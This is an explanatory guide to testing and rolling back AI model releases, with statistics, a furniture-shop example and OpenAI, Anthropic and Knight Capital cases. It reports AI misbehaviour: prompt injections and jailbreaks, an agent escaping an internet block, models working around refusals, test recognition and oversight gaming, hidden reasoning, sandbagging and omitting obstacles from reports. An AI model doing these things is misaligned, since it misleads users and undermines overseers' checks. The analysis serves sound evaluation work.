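Teams check failed tests much more closely than passed ones. If a team looks for grading errors only among the failures, every correction will favour release, and failures wrongly graded as passes will stay hidden. For each failure it rechecks, the team should also read 20 or 30 conversations that passed. Someone with no stake in the launch date should do the reading, with a limit of perhaps two days, after which the failure stands.

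If the test turns out to be faulty, the candidate still hasn't passed. The developer has to fix the test and rerun it on both versions.

### Measuring frequency and severity

The shop can learn very little about the true leak rate from one leak in 300 conversations. The rate could be anywhere from about one in 12,000 to one in 54, so the shop runs 3,000 new conversations. It finds 12 leaks, a rate of 0.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2% to 0.7%.

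In all of those conversations a stranger is trying to get an address. If only about five real conversations a week are like that, the shop can expect roughly one leak a year. That rate would be trivial for wrong delivery dates, but it is probably too high for leaked addresses, which can't be taken back.

A determined stranger will also try more than once. At a 0.4% chance of success per attempt, 100 attempts give a 33% chance of at least one success, and each attempt is free. For deliberate misuse, the shop should therefore measure the chance of at least one success over many attempts. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, did this for GPT-6 Astra with 1,810 *prompt injections*, which are instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page. OpenAI reports an estimated success rate of 8.5% with 15 attempts per scenario, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

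In OpenAI's simulated office tasks, Astra caused some kind of unwanted outcome 3.4% of the time without extra instructions, but the rate for unauthorised transactions was 6.8%. A company that lets the model spend money should look at the higher figure.

### Choosing a response

Only retraining can remove the fault from the model itself. It may take weeks and can damage something that used to work. The shop can't retrain a model it rents, but it can rewrite the prompt, which is faster but less reliable.

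A compensating safeguard is usually quicker. It works best when ordinary software can check the assistant's action before it takes effect, such as a payment before it is made or a message before it reaches the customer. If the assistant leaks an address in 0.4% of attempts and a filter catches 90% of the leaks, only 0.04% of attempts should succeed. But a filter that looks for postcodes will miss an address spelled out in words, and a stranger who gets one such reply will ask for another, so the shop has to test the assistant and the filter together.

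A safeguard can reduce some failures much more than others. On its office tasks, OpenAI gave its models a policy on when to stop and ask the user for approval. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the policy cut unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%, but data leaks only from 14.1% to 8.8%. The policy also depends on the model obeying it, whereas a payment system that blocks a second refund works whatever the model does.

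A monitor that alerts staff limits the harm only if they act on the alert. In September 2026 an OpenAI agent in training got past a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system alerted the company after 15 minutes, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the training run. If the shop's assistant is sending out addresses on a Saturday night and the alert is an email to the office, nobody will read it until Monday.

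Narrowing access is often the easiest response, though teams tend to think of it last. The shop can stop the assistant from seeing addresses and pass those questions to staff, which might take an afternoon to set up. In OpenAI's tests of *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for prohibited help with cyberattacks, leaving 8.5% for other safeguards. OpenAI adds classifiers outside the model and narrows access by user, with stricter treatment for accounts it considers higher risk.

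Cancelling a release makes sense when the fault affects the model's main job and outside controls are unlikely to catch it. That was arguably true of GPT-6.1 Astra, which didn't always report its own actions accurately. A filter that recognises postcodes can't easily detect that an assistant reported phoning a warehouse but never did.

The shop should pick the cheapest response that brings the measured risk below its limit. For the address leak, that means removing the access.

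### GPT-5.6 in August 2026

OpenAI used a compensating safeguard when it replaced ChatGPT's everyday models on 6 August 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.5 Instant, on gore and prohibited sexual content. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, did worse on gore. OpenAI released both with an additional safeguard outside the model to keep graphic erotic text from reaching users. It also restricted sexual content and gore further for people it believed to be under 18.

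For sexual content this was a reasonable choice, because software can check the text before the user sees it. OpenAI had deliberately tested the models without outside safeguards to see how they behaved alone, so those scores can't show whether the added safeguard works. A decision like this needs a second round of tests with the safeguard switched on. The choice is harder to justify for gore, because the additional protections OpenAI described for it were for teenagers.

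OpenAI also found a significant regression on self-harm in GPT-5.6 Sol, in long simulated conversations with deliberately difficult users. It saw no increase in bad responses on self-harm in its experiments with real users, and said it would keep monitoring and investigate why the two results differed.

The result from real users deserves some weight, because the simulated conversations were unusually hard. But bad responses on self-harm are presumably rare, and a small experiment would miss a change in them. If they rose from 10 to 12 in every 100,000 conversations, the company would need about 3.4 million conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. OpenAI has enough users for an experiment of that size, but few other companies do. Even then, an average over all users could hide harm to the small number who talk to the model for hours while in crisis,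 which is the harm the simulations are meant to find.

On difficult medical, legal and financial questions, GPT-5.6 Luna made over 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant, and Sol's errors fell by roughly 60% on every set of questions. Keeping the old model would have left users with many wrong answers about medicine. OpenAI was probably right to release the update, but its decision would have been easier to defend if it had first explained the self-harm result, or had kept the old model for conversations where that risk appeared.

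### Retesting the repaired version

A fix can cause new problems. Suppose the shop adds the line "Never discuss addresses" to the prompt. The leaks stop, but the assistant now refuses to tell customers whether their own delivery address is correct. The shop would miss this if it reran only the failed test.

A repair that makes a model refuse more often also needs to be tested on legitimate requests, just as the refund test needs valid claims. OpenAI measured how safely GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests and how often it refused harmless ones, and reported an improvement on both.

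The retest should include new cases. After engineers spend a week adjusting the prompt to fix 12 conversations, those 12 will pass, but similar ones may not. OpenAI handled this well when it tested Astra against a fixed set of jailbreaks. Half the prompts came from an automated attacker that wasn't used to produce the training data, so the model couldn't simply have learned that attacker's patterns.

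A full retest can be slow and expensive, and teams will want to skip the parts that seem unrelated to the change. A team whose test suite takes seven minutes should run all of it. A frontier developer, whose retest may take weeks with outside experts, can reasonably rerun a smaller set after a narrow change to a filter, but after retraining the model it should repeat every test that could block the release.

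### What a pass proves

Suppose the repaired assistant leaks no addresses in 300 new conversations. If the true leak rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no leaks in *n* independent trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With a leak rate of 1%, the shop would still get a clean result in 300 trials 4.9% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), so at the usual 95% confidence, 300 clean trials rule out only rates above about 1%. This limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials. A clean result in 3,000 trials still allows a rate of about 0.1%, and the shop would need 300,000 clean trials to lower the limit to one in 100,000.

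Repeated retests weaken even this evidence. If the shop makes ten small changes that have no effect and runs 300 new conversations after each, an assistant with a 1% leak rate has about a 40% chance of passing at least once. The shop should record every attempt and require a larger test after the second or third.

It takes many more trials to show that a candidate is no worse than the incumbent. Suppose the incumbent wrongly pays 1% of invalid refund claims, and the shop will tolerate a rise of half a percentage point. It accepts a 5% chance of passing a candidate that is exactly half a point worse, and wants an 80% chance of passing one that is just as good as the incumbent. The number of trials for each model is

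n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.005² ≈ 4,900

The values 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution's values for the 5% and the 80%. At about six seconds a test, the pace in Maiorano's study of a marketing assistant, 4,900 trials would take about eight hours, so the shop could run them overnight. But the number of trials grows with the square of the precision, so for a margin of a tenth of a point, the shop would need about 122,000 trials per model.

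These limits also assume that the marker catches every failure. If it misses one leak in five, 300 clean results are consistent with a true leak rate of up to about 1.25%.

The conversations must also resemble the ones customers will have, and no formula can guarantee that. In one OpenAI test, a second model refused to let the model being tested take an action. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. In a similar test, where the obstacle was an ordinary access error or warning, Astra looked for a way around it in 19% of runs and Sol in 64%. Both tests concern respect for restrictions, so anyone who saw only the first result would have thought far too highly of Astra.

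Another of Astra's clean results did not hold when OpenAI changed the setup. In the simulated office tasks, Astra disrupted no services without the policy on asking for approval, but with the policy it disrupted a service in 0.3% of runs. A policy that tells a model to ask first is unlikely to cause disruptions, so the difference may well be chance. If so, Astra was also capable of disrupting services without the policy and happened not to in those runs.

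### When a model recognises a test

Passing a safety evaluation is weaker evidence that a model is safe if the model behaves better in tests than with real users. A model trained on thousands of artificial situations may have learned to be careful whenever a situation looks artificial, even if it has no plan to deceive.

Suppose the shop's assistant recognises half of the 300 test conversations as tests and never leaks an address in those. Only the other 150 show how it treats real customers, and if they contain no leaks, its real leak rate could still be as high as 2%. If it recognises nine in ten, only 30 conversations count, and the limit rises to almost 10%. If it recognises all of them, the test provides no evidence of how it treats real customers.

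Developers look for signs of this in the *chain of thought*, the working that a model writes before it answers. OpenAI uses "metagaming" for reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model, and "oversight gaming" for acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. The distinction is useful because a model can write that a task looks like a test and then do it normally. But this method finds only what the model writes down, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra can control its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information there.

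OpenAI revised its account of Astra's alignment tests on 9 September, six days after release, to be clearer about these limits. One of those tests followed the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI took extremely difficult hacking puzzles and added an easier target, which a well-behaved model should leave alone, to the surrounding test software. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target 55.4% of the time, while Astra never did.

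A difference that large isn't due to chance, and OpenAI says it did not build training exercises to match this test. But the test used only two kinds of planted target, and a model that suspected a trap would also have left them alone. OpenAI says the zero result doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use.

One remedy is to build tests from real work, which should be harder to distinguish from normal use. OpenAI took more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff and simulated Astra doing them. Astra received about 53% fewer flags for more serious misbehaviour than Sol. This is better evidence than another invented scenario, although OpenAI's engineers may ask for different things than its customers do. However, a judge identified the misbehaviour by reading the chain of thought, and Astra's chain of thought reveals less than Sol's. Some of the improvement could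 come from Astra writing less about what it was doing, so a check based on actions alone would be valuable.

The shop can at least make its tests less obvious by replacing order number 12345 and the customer name Test Testerson with realistic ones.

A model that recognises a test of dangerous abilities may instead do worse than it can. Developers call this sandbagging, and it could lead a company to release a model without the safeguards it needs. OpenAI's own biological tests of GPT-6.2 Astra suggested little progress since GPT-6 Astra, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. thezvi suspects that the model recognised OpenAI's tests and underperformed. That is possible, since OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform without detection when told to. But the two organisations may have measured different skills, and a third, SecureBio, found both gains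 and losses. The safest course after such a disagreement is to choose safeguards based on the highest credible score.

### GPT-6 Luna in October 2026

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model for ChatGPT's free users and subscribers to its cheap Go plan, to make answers shorter and reduce flattery. The Argentine news site Infobae (2026) reported that the new version made more factual errors than the previous one on all six of OpenAI's measures, citing an addendum to the model's system card on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page. OpenAI showed the errors in a chart but gave no figures in the text.

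The health scores also fell. Infobae reports the scores for both October versions, and OpenAI's August card reports those for their predecessor, GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Luna, August | GPT-6 Luna, 7 October | GPT-6 Luna, 29 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 53.3 | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 28.7 | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 94.8 | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 44.1 | 48.2 | 47.4 |

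On MentalHealthBench, which covers mental-health situations, the score dropped from 51.73 to 48.68. The standard error, a measure of how much a score varies by chance, was about 0.97 for the new version. If it was the same for the old one and the two samples were independent, then

z = (51.73 − 48.68) / √(0.97² + 0.97²) = 3.05 / 1.37 ≈ 2.2

Two equally good versions would differ by at least this much about 2.6% of the time. The 95% interval for the drop is 0.4 to 5.7 points, so the loss is probably real but could be tiny. If both versions answered the same questions, a paired comparison would probably narrow the interval. If the largest acceptable drop is one point, it would be correct, based on this test alone, to hold the release and test more questions.

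The other results make chance a less likely explanation, since all five health scores and all six factual measures got worse. These 11 results aren't all independent, though. In August OpenAI used three sets of factual questions and reported two error rates for each: the share of claims that were wrong and the share of answers with at least one wrong claim. If the October measures are the same, the six factual results come from three sets of questions.

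Shorter answers do little to excuse the lower scores. The average answer shrank from 3,361 to 2,970 characters, and OpenAI's length adjustment favors shorter answers. If those lengths are for the main HealthBench test and the August formula still applied, the adjustment gave the new version about 2.3 extra points, yet its score still fell by 2.2 points. Shorter answers also have less room for mistakes, so the share of answers with an error should have gone down.

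There is a case for the release. Flattery can do harm, as OpenAI learned from GPT-4o. Many people prefer short answers, and the new version still made fewer factual errors than the August model. Its scores fell least, by 0.8 points, on HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI considers the most informative of the four tests for its frontier models. OpenAI says noise will soon hide further progress on the original HealthBench. But Luna scores well below the frontier models, and its users are mostly members of the public, so the tests for clinicians are not the best guide to how well it serves them.

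The comparison with August is also less reassuring than it sounds. Users on 28 October had the version from 7 October, and for them factual accuracy got worse. On three of the four HealthBench tests, the new version scored below even the August model. Scores from different cards may not be strictly comparable, because OpenAI changes its graders and settings, but the main score seems to have fallen by 2.9 points and then by another 2.2. A limit of three points per release would have allowed both drops, although together they exceed five points.

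There is little evidence for the benefit. Infobae cites the specialist site Mixed, which pointed out that OpenAI's note included no example conversations and no comparative results on flattery. The public therefore has to rely on OpenAI's word for the improvement, though it has measurements of the regressions.

*OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users*, in The Free Press Journal, cites OpenAI's count of more than 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users and confirms that Free and Go users get Luna. If such a model gives a billion answers a week, one extra error per 1,000 answers means a million more wrong answers. Waiting seems to do little harm by comparison, because the existing model was three weeks old and worked reasonably well. OpenAI could have tried to reduce the flattery without shortening the answers so much.

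On the published evidence, OpenAI should probably have held the update. It may have had internal results on flattery that justified the losses, but if so, it should have published them alongside those losses. The addendum reported by Infobae also does not specify what drop in accuracy, if any, would have stopped the release.

### GPT-6.2 in November 2026

GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol had become easier to jailbreak, so OpenAI adjusted their refusal boundaries for high-risk requests before releasing them, according to the safety overview that thezvi quotes. He reads this as a partial fix. OpenAI also tightened access to the more permissive versions of GPT-6.2 Astra, and planned at launch to reduce cybersecurity refusals only for a small group with separate approval.

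Making a model refuse more requests helps when it previously answered requests it had identified as dangerous. It helps less when an attacker disguises a dangerous request as harmless, because the model doesn't detect that it should refuse. OpenAI therefore needed to rerun the jailbreak tests with new attacks and check that security professionals could still get help with ordinary work. Limiting who can use the permissive versions is also sensible because it works even when the refusals fail.

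The new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but they were more likely to omit known obstacles, and OpenAI left this tendency in place. The company evidently treats it as a distinct problem, because its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception".

Suppose a customer asks the shop's AI assistant to cancel a sofa order, and the courier's system rejects the request because the van has already left. The assistant replies that it has sent the cancellation request. This is true but omits the rejection, so the sofa arrives when the customer has not taken time off work to receive it. Stricter refusal rules would not prevent this, because neither the request nor the reply looks dangerous. The shop could reduce the harm by showing customers any error from the courier's system directly, instead of relying on the assistant to mention it.

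The fault resembles the inaccurate reporting that contributed to the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI may have judged it less serious because an omission is milder than a false claim, and because the new models had no general regression on staying within their authority. The distinction would be fair if the omissions were rare and minor. But the overview doesn't include a rate, and a fault in 2% of reports would justify a different decision than a fault in 20% of them.

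GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, which makes "about as well" hard to interpret. Suppose two models each fail 3% of the tests, and neither fails a test it recognises. If the older model recognises 20% of the tests, it fails 3.75% of the rest. If the newer one recognises 60%, it fails 7.5% of the rest, and could be twice as likely to fail with real users despite the same score. A company comparing two versions should therefore report recognition rates beside the results, and give less weight to a matching score when the new version recognises more of the tests.

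The new models had practical advantages. OpenAI cut GPT-6.2 Astra's input and output prices by 20% compared with GPT-6 Astra, and on its internal test of long professional projects the model scored 6.2 points higher while writing 22% less. Those gains matter most to customers who hand over long pieces of work and read only the final report, but these customers are also the most likely to be hurt when the report omits an obstacle. The release is defensible if OpenAI retested the jailbreak repair thoroughly and found the omissions to be minor. OpenAI deferred fixing the omissions, and like any deferred fix, this one needs an owner and a deadline.

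## Proving before launch that the release can be undone

Even thorough tests miss some faults. When a fault reaches customers, a rollback is usually the quickest remedy, but it works only if the incumbent still runs properly after the candidate has been in use. The furniture shop can check this in a day or so before launch. If it doesn't, it may not discover a problem with the rollback until it needs one, for example because the new assistant is paying refunds to the wrong people.

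### What has to come back together

If the shop restores the old model but leaves the new prompt in place, customers get a combination that nobody has tested. Each part of a release can break the old version in a different way.

| Part | How the old version can fail after the new one has run |
|---|---|
| Weights | The supplier has retired the old model, or the name the shop calls now leads to the new one |
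| System prompt | The shop shortened the prompt for the new model, and the old model needed the missing lines |
| Filters | Staff adjusted the filters to the new model's wording, and they now block good answers from the old one |
| Tool definitions | The refund tool now requires a reason code that the old model doesn't supply |
| Stored memory | The old model misreads notes that the new model wrote about customers |
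| Data formats | Orders saved since the launch have a layout that the old software can't read |
| Serving software | Engineers upgraded it for the new model, and the old model runs slowly or answers differently on it |
| Hardware | The company has given the old model's servers to the new one |

The shop should give the whole combination a single version number and store it as one unit. AWS advises that teams choosing a version to return to should be able to compare its source code and software libraries with those of the current release. For an AI product, the comparison should also cover prompts, filters and tools.

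A rollback also needs hardware, which companies easily overlook because it isn't stored in any file. Suppose a developer needs 100 servers to run its old model at the busiest hour, and reassigns 70 of them on launch day. At that hour, it could then return only 30% of its traffic to the old model, and the remaining users would get slow answers or errors. It would be safer to reassign the servers gradually as confidence in the new model grows.

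The shop, by contrast, can't restore weights that it rents. After an unannounced change of the kind Chishti and colleagues describe, it may have no earlier version to go back to. If the supplier offers dated versions, the shop should send a real request to the old one just before launch and check that the supplier won't retire it within the next few weeks.

If the supplier can't promise that, the shop needs another fallback. It could keep a second supplier's model that has passed the blocking tests, or hand conversations to staff. But if the assistant handles 6,000 conversations a week and a service agent can manage 200, the shop would need 30 agents to take over. If it has only four, they can handle refunds and addresses, and the shop can offer other customers a contact form.

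### Changing a data format in two steps

Amazon's engineers found that the most common obstacle to rolling back is a protocol change, meaning a change in how programs store data or exchange messages. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* gives the example of a new version that compresses data before saving it. Once the new version has saved any data, restoring the old one is unsafe because it can't decompress the files.

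The change can be as small as one number. Suppose two servers signal to each other every five seconds to show that they are working, and an engineer changes the interval to ten. A server still running the old version receives no signal for more than five seconds, treats the other as failed, and closes the connection. This can happen during rollout or rollback, whenever both versions run side by side.

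AWS avoids the problem by splitting the change into two releases. In its example, a service switches from storing data in XML to storing it in JSON, another common text format.

| Version | Can read | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| V1, the original | XML | XML |
| V2, "Prepare" | XML and JSON | XML |
| V3, "Activate" | XML and JSON | JSON |

AWS can return from V2 to V1 because no JSON exists yet, and from V3 to V2 because V2 reads both formats. It can't return from V3 to V1, so it usually waits a few days between releasing V2 and V3 to make sure that nobody needs V1 again. It also confirms that every server has V2 before any server gets V3, because a server still on V1 couldn't read the new data. The software has to keep reading XML until every old record has been rewritten.

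The shop therefore has to start preparing before launch week. It would roll back to V2, so V2 has to pass the blocking tests and serve customers for a few days before the new assistant launches.

A language model adds a difficulty that AWS's example doesn't have, because the old model may read a new record without error and still misunderstand it. If the old assistant saved notes such as "wants evening delivery" and the new one writes "slot pref PM2", the old model may take PM2 for a second parcel. Before launch, the shop could give the old model 200 notes in the new style and ask it questions about them. If it answers incorrectly, the shop can add an explanation of the new style to the old prompt, which does the same job as the Prepare step.

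### What studies of upgrades have found

*Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2021) examines 123 failures from the bug reports of eight widely used open-source systems for storing and processing data. Each failure occurs only while a system is changing versions. In about two-thirds of them, the two versions couldn't work with each other's output. Stored data accounted for 60% of these incompatibilities and network messages for 40%.

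In about a third of the incompatibilities, as in the PM2 note, one version could read the data the other had written but handled it wrongly. In the rest, it couldn't read the data at all.

Upgrade failures tend to be serious. About 67% affected all or most users, compared with 24% of failures in general, and 63% were discovered only in production. Rolling back doesn't always help, because a failed upgrade can damage stored data. Zhang and colleagues mention a 2014 upgrade at Dropbox that caused severe data loss and took around two days to fix.

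Most of the faults were easy to reproduce. Running two consecutive versions would have exposed more than 80% of them, and more than 70% needed only tests that the developers already had. Standard testing, however, runs one version at a time. Zhang and colleagues built a tool that reuses existing tests during an upgrade, and it found 20 unknown failures in four systems. *UpFuzz* (Han, P C and colleagues, 2026) presents a later tool that looks specifically for incompatible data formats. Six of the bugs it found crash a whole cluster of servers, and four lose or corrupt data.

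This is good evidence for testing the move between versions, but it doesn't show how common such failures are. Zhang and colleagues searched for reports containing the word "upgrade", so every case in their sample was an upgrade failure. They also note that users may not have reported failures they fixed by going back to the old version. So the sample probably leaves out many successful rollbacks.

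An earlier random sample is a better guide to how common upgrade failures are. Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, investigated 198 user-reported failures in five similar systems. According to Zhang and colleagues, only seven of those (3.5%) were upgrade failures. Still, the conclusion in the 2014 paper's title fits rollback well, because rollback code, like error-handling code, rarely runs until something has gone wrong, and a mistake in it can go unnoticed for years.

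### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital was a stockbroker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million through a faulty release, and its attempt to undo the release made the problem worse. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. Knight consented to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

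Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Its servers still held code called Power Peg, which the company had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg was supposed to stop sending small orders once a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg.

In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. To switch it on, the company reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg. It installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked the work.

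When trading opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, each flagged order started Power Peg, which no longer had its counter and so kept buying and selling. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades, about 19,000 per order. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but staff didn't usually read those messages as they came in.

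While looking for the cause, Knight's engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. Flagged orders kept arriving and now started Power Peg on those servers too.

Power Peg had sat on Knight's servers for years without trouble because nothing was switching it on. When the engineers restored the old code, the flagged orders that switched it on were still coming in. A drill that removed the new code while flagged test orders were arriving would have revealed the danger. An AI company makes the same mistake when it restores an old model and keeps sending it requests designed for the new one.

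Knight should also have disconnected the router before trying a rollback. The firm was losing more than $10 million a minute on average, and disconnecting the router would have stopped the losses whatever their cause. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned, and that its technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. The shop should have a switch that stops all automatic refunds, and staff should use it before they change versions.

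The disaster began with the missed server, not the bad rollback, and the SEC thought a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented it. The SEC's order doesn't state how much of the $460 million loss came after Knight's engineers removed the new code, so the case shows that a rollback can make an incident worse, but not by how much.

### A rollback drill, step by step

AWS tests a change by installing it on about half of the servers in a test environment, then on all of them, and then rolling it back in the same stages, with simulated traffic running throughout. Each stage lasts long enough for every background job to run at least once. The shop can adapt this test for its assistant.

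1. Set up a test copy of the whole service with the incumbent on it, and run the blocking tests to get a baseline.
2. Release the candidate to half of the test servers, with staff and invented customers as the test group, and then to the rest.
3. Have the candidate create new data. It should take orders, save notes about customers, pay test refunds, and leave some conversations unfinished.
4. Raise the traffic to the level of a busy Saturday and order the return to the incumbent.
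5. Rerun the blocking tests on the incumbent, including cases that involve the orders and notes that the candidate created.
6. Record the time from the order until the candidate gives its last answer.
7. Delete the test data, and write down who may order a real rollback and who stands in when that person is away.

AWS learned from its own mistakes that a test environment can mislead. In one case, each service had a single server, so the old and new versions never ran together as they would in production. In another, there were several servers, but engineers updated them all at once to save time, so the versions again never ran together. The order of the steps also matters. When a data format changes, AWS updates the programs that read the data before those that write it, and reverses that order when rolling back.

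The unfinished conversations in step 3 are easy to forget. A system may keep sending a customer's follow-up messages to the server that answered the first one. If the rollback redirects only new conversations, customers who are already in one will stay on the faulty version.

How fast the rollback needs to be depends on how quickly the fault does harm. In the earlier example, the shop's faulty assistant wrongly paid £6,000 a week in refunds, or about £36 an hour. A three-hour rollback would cost the shop just over £100, so there is little reason to pay for a faster one. Most of the loss comes from the two weeks the shop takes to notice the fault. If the fault leaks addresses, each hour could hurt someone, so the shop should cut off access at once and roll back afterwards.

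#### Checking that the rollback happened

A rollback can fail while the records show success. *Audit-First Rollback Semantics for Safety-Critical Deployment Pipelines* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this happens. In one, a monitoring program crashes during a trial of a new version. The log shows that the deployment failed, but the new version continues to serve requests. In the other, the rollback fails, but the log still shows that the system has returned to the old version.

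Qin and colleagues propose attempting the rollback first and writing the record afterwards. If the attempt fails, the record has to show the failure so that staff know to check by hand. They tested this safeguard by deliberately causing faults at 12 points in a deployment system, 600 times with the safeguard and 600 times without it. The record matched the version in use in all 600 trials with the safeguard and in 200 of the 600 without it.

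The researchers chose where to cause the faults, so this doesn't mean that ordinary logs are wrong two-thirds of the time. The guarantee also doesn't cover a computer that fails halfway through the rollback. The shop can easily guard against the fault by attaching the version number to every reply and, after a rollback, checking the replies instead of relying on the log.

#### Who may order it

A working rollback helps only if someone decides to use it. *Failures and Fixes* (2020), a study of how software teams respond to incidents, describes one incident in which a deployment triggered the fault, but the responders decided against rolling it back because they couldn't see how it could be responsible. Rollback helped resolve five other incidents in the study. In one of them, the responder tried it early because they correctly suspected that the deployment had introduced a defect.

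The shop should let the person on duty order a rollback without first proving the cause or asking the product manager. An unnecessary rollback costs the shop a few days of the new assistant's benefits, which is a small loss at £1,500 a week. When it plans its staged release, the shop should decide which conditions should prompt a rollback.

#### What a successful drill proves

One successful drill is weak statistical evidence, since a rollback that fails half the time would still pass it half the time. Even 20 successes in a row don't rule out a failure rate of about 14%. A drill's value depends mostly on what it covers. If the candidate has created every kind of data that customers will create, and the incumbent has handled all of it, the drill has ruled out the most likely causes of failure. The result is no longer valid once the shop changes a tool, a data format or the serving software.

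A drill can itself cause damage. In October 2011, ten months before its disaster, Knight tested its emergency recovery over a weekend. On Monday morning one of its trading desks was still using the test data to generate prices, and the company lost nearly $7.5 million, according to the SEC. This is why step 7 includes deleting the test data. Someone other than the person who ran the drill should confirm that the data is gone.

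### When nobody knows which change to undo

Anthropic's serving faults in August and September 2025 lasted for weeks, although the company could reverse each one once it had found it.

| Fault | Began | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Fix first released on 4 September |
| Stray characters in replies | 25 August | Rollback on 2 September |
| Faulty word selection | 25 or 26 August | Rollbacks on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

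The routing fault lasted longest, and the fix didn't reach all of Anthropic's own platform until 16 September. Rolling back the word-selection change took nine to 18 days, depending on the model. Anthropic also rolled it back for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, though it couldn't reproduce the bug there.

At first the reports looked like the usual complaints. By late August three faults were active at once, each causing different symptoms on different platforms, and the reports didn't point to a single cause. Some users had serious trouble because the system kept sending their follow-up messages to the same wrong server, while others noticed nothing. The company's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but staff didn't immediately connect the increase with a routine load-balancing change made that day.

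Anthropic might have shortened the episode by undoing recent changes before it understood them. If on 30 August it had reversed every change from the previous week that could affect the models' answers, it would probably have removed the stray characters and the word-selection fault, and brought the misrouted requests back near their original level. It would also have gone a few days without that week's other improvements, possibly including security fixes. This is much easier to recommend now that we know three of those changes were harmful.

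The word-selection fault also shows that an old version can depend on a patch whose full effect nobody understands. In December 2024 Anthropic found that its software sometimes dropped the most likely next word, and added a workaround. In August 2025 it rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing the rewrite had fixed the underlying problem. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug, which then began to affect users. An engineer rebuilding an old version from memory could easily leave out a patch like that, so it's safer to restore the exact version that worked.

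Anthropic's account doesn't mention a failed rollback. The delay came from noticing the problem and finding its causes, and a rollback drill would have done little to speed up either.

### How often a failed rollback is to blame

An untested rollback plan can prolong an incident or make it worse, as it did at Knight. Some engineers also call such plans a common cause of deployment failure, which is usually wrong if taken literally, because a rollback normally starts after something else has failed. There seems to be no published figure for how often untested rollback plans prolong or worsen incidents in AI services.

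The closest evidence comes from *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which examined incidents in Microsoft's generative-AI services between June 2020 and February 2024. Engineers resolved 15.2% of the serious incidents by rollback, twice the share they resolved by fixing code. On average, incidents in the AI services took 72% longer to bring under control than those in Microsoft's other cloud services, and the difference held for every type of remedy.

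The 15.2% covers rollbacks that worked. If a team tried a rollback that didn't help and then repaired the code, the study would probably list the incident as a code repair. If rollback resolved 15 of 100 incidents, the published percentage would be the same whether teams had tried it 16 times and failed once or tried it 30 times and failed 15 times.

A second, more recent Microsoft study, *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), classified 156 serious incidents from April to June 2025. Nearly half needed no action beyond monitoring. Engineers resolved another 28% with a "hotfix", a category that covers any change to code or settings and so may include rollbacks. The study records only the first action that worked, so, like the earlier study, it leaves out failed attempts.

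Ranganathan and colleagues traced about 60% of the incidents to the software that runs the models, mostly timeouts and overload. Returning to an older model version often won't fix those, because a sudden rush of customers can overload it too. They attributed only two of the 156 incidents to operational problems during a rollout. Releases may have contributed to others, such as those involving wrong settings, but these figures give no reason to think that failed rollbacks caused most of the incidents.

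Outage registries could fill the gap. *AIDA* (2026) lists 727 incidents at Anthropic and 650 at OpenAI between January 2025 and October 2026, or about one a day at each company. It summarizes the number of incidents and hours of disruption for each provider. If the companies also published whether they attempted a rollback, whether it worked and how long it took, researchers could calculate a rollback failure rate within a few months.

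Even then, the result would mostly concern services that stopped working or slowed down. An outage registry is unlikely to list an assistant that flatters people or overstates what it has done, because the assistant still answers on time. Invalid or poor output was the main symptom in only 14.5% of the serious incidents that Chen and colleagues studied in Microsoft's AI services, though customers probably don't report every bad answer.

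Without a failure rate, the shop can still work out when a drill is worth its cost. Suppose one release in ten needs a rollback, and a failed rollback would leave the refund fault running for another week at a cost of £6,000. A drill takes an engineer a day and costs £300. It pays for itself if the chance that an untested rollback would fail is more than

£300 / (0.1 × £6,000) = 50%

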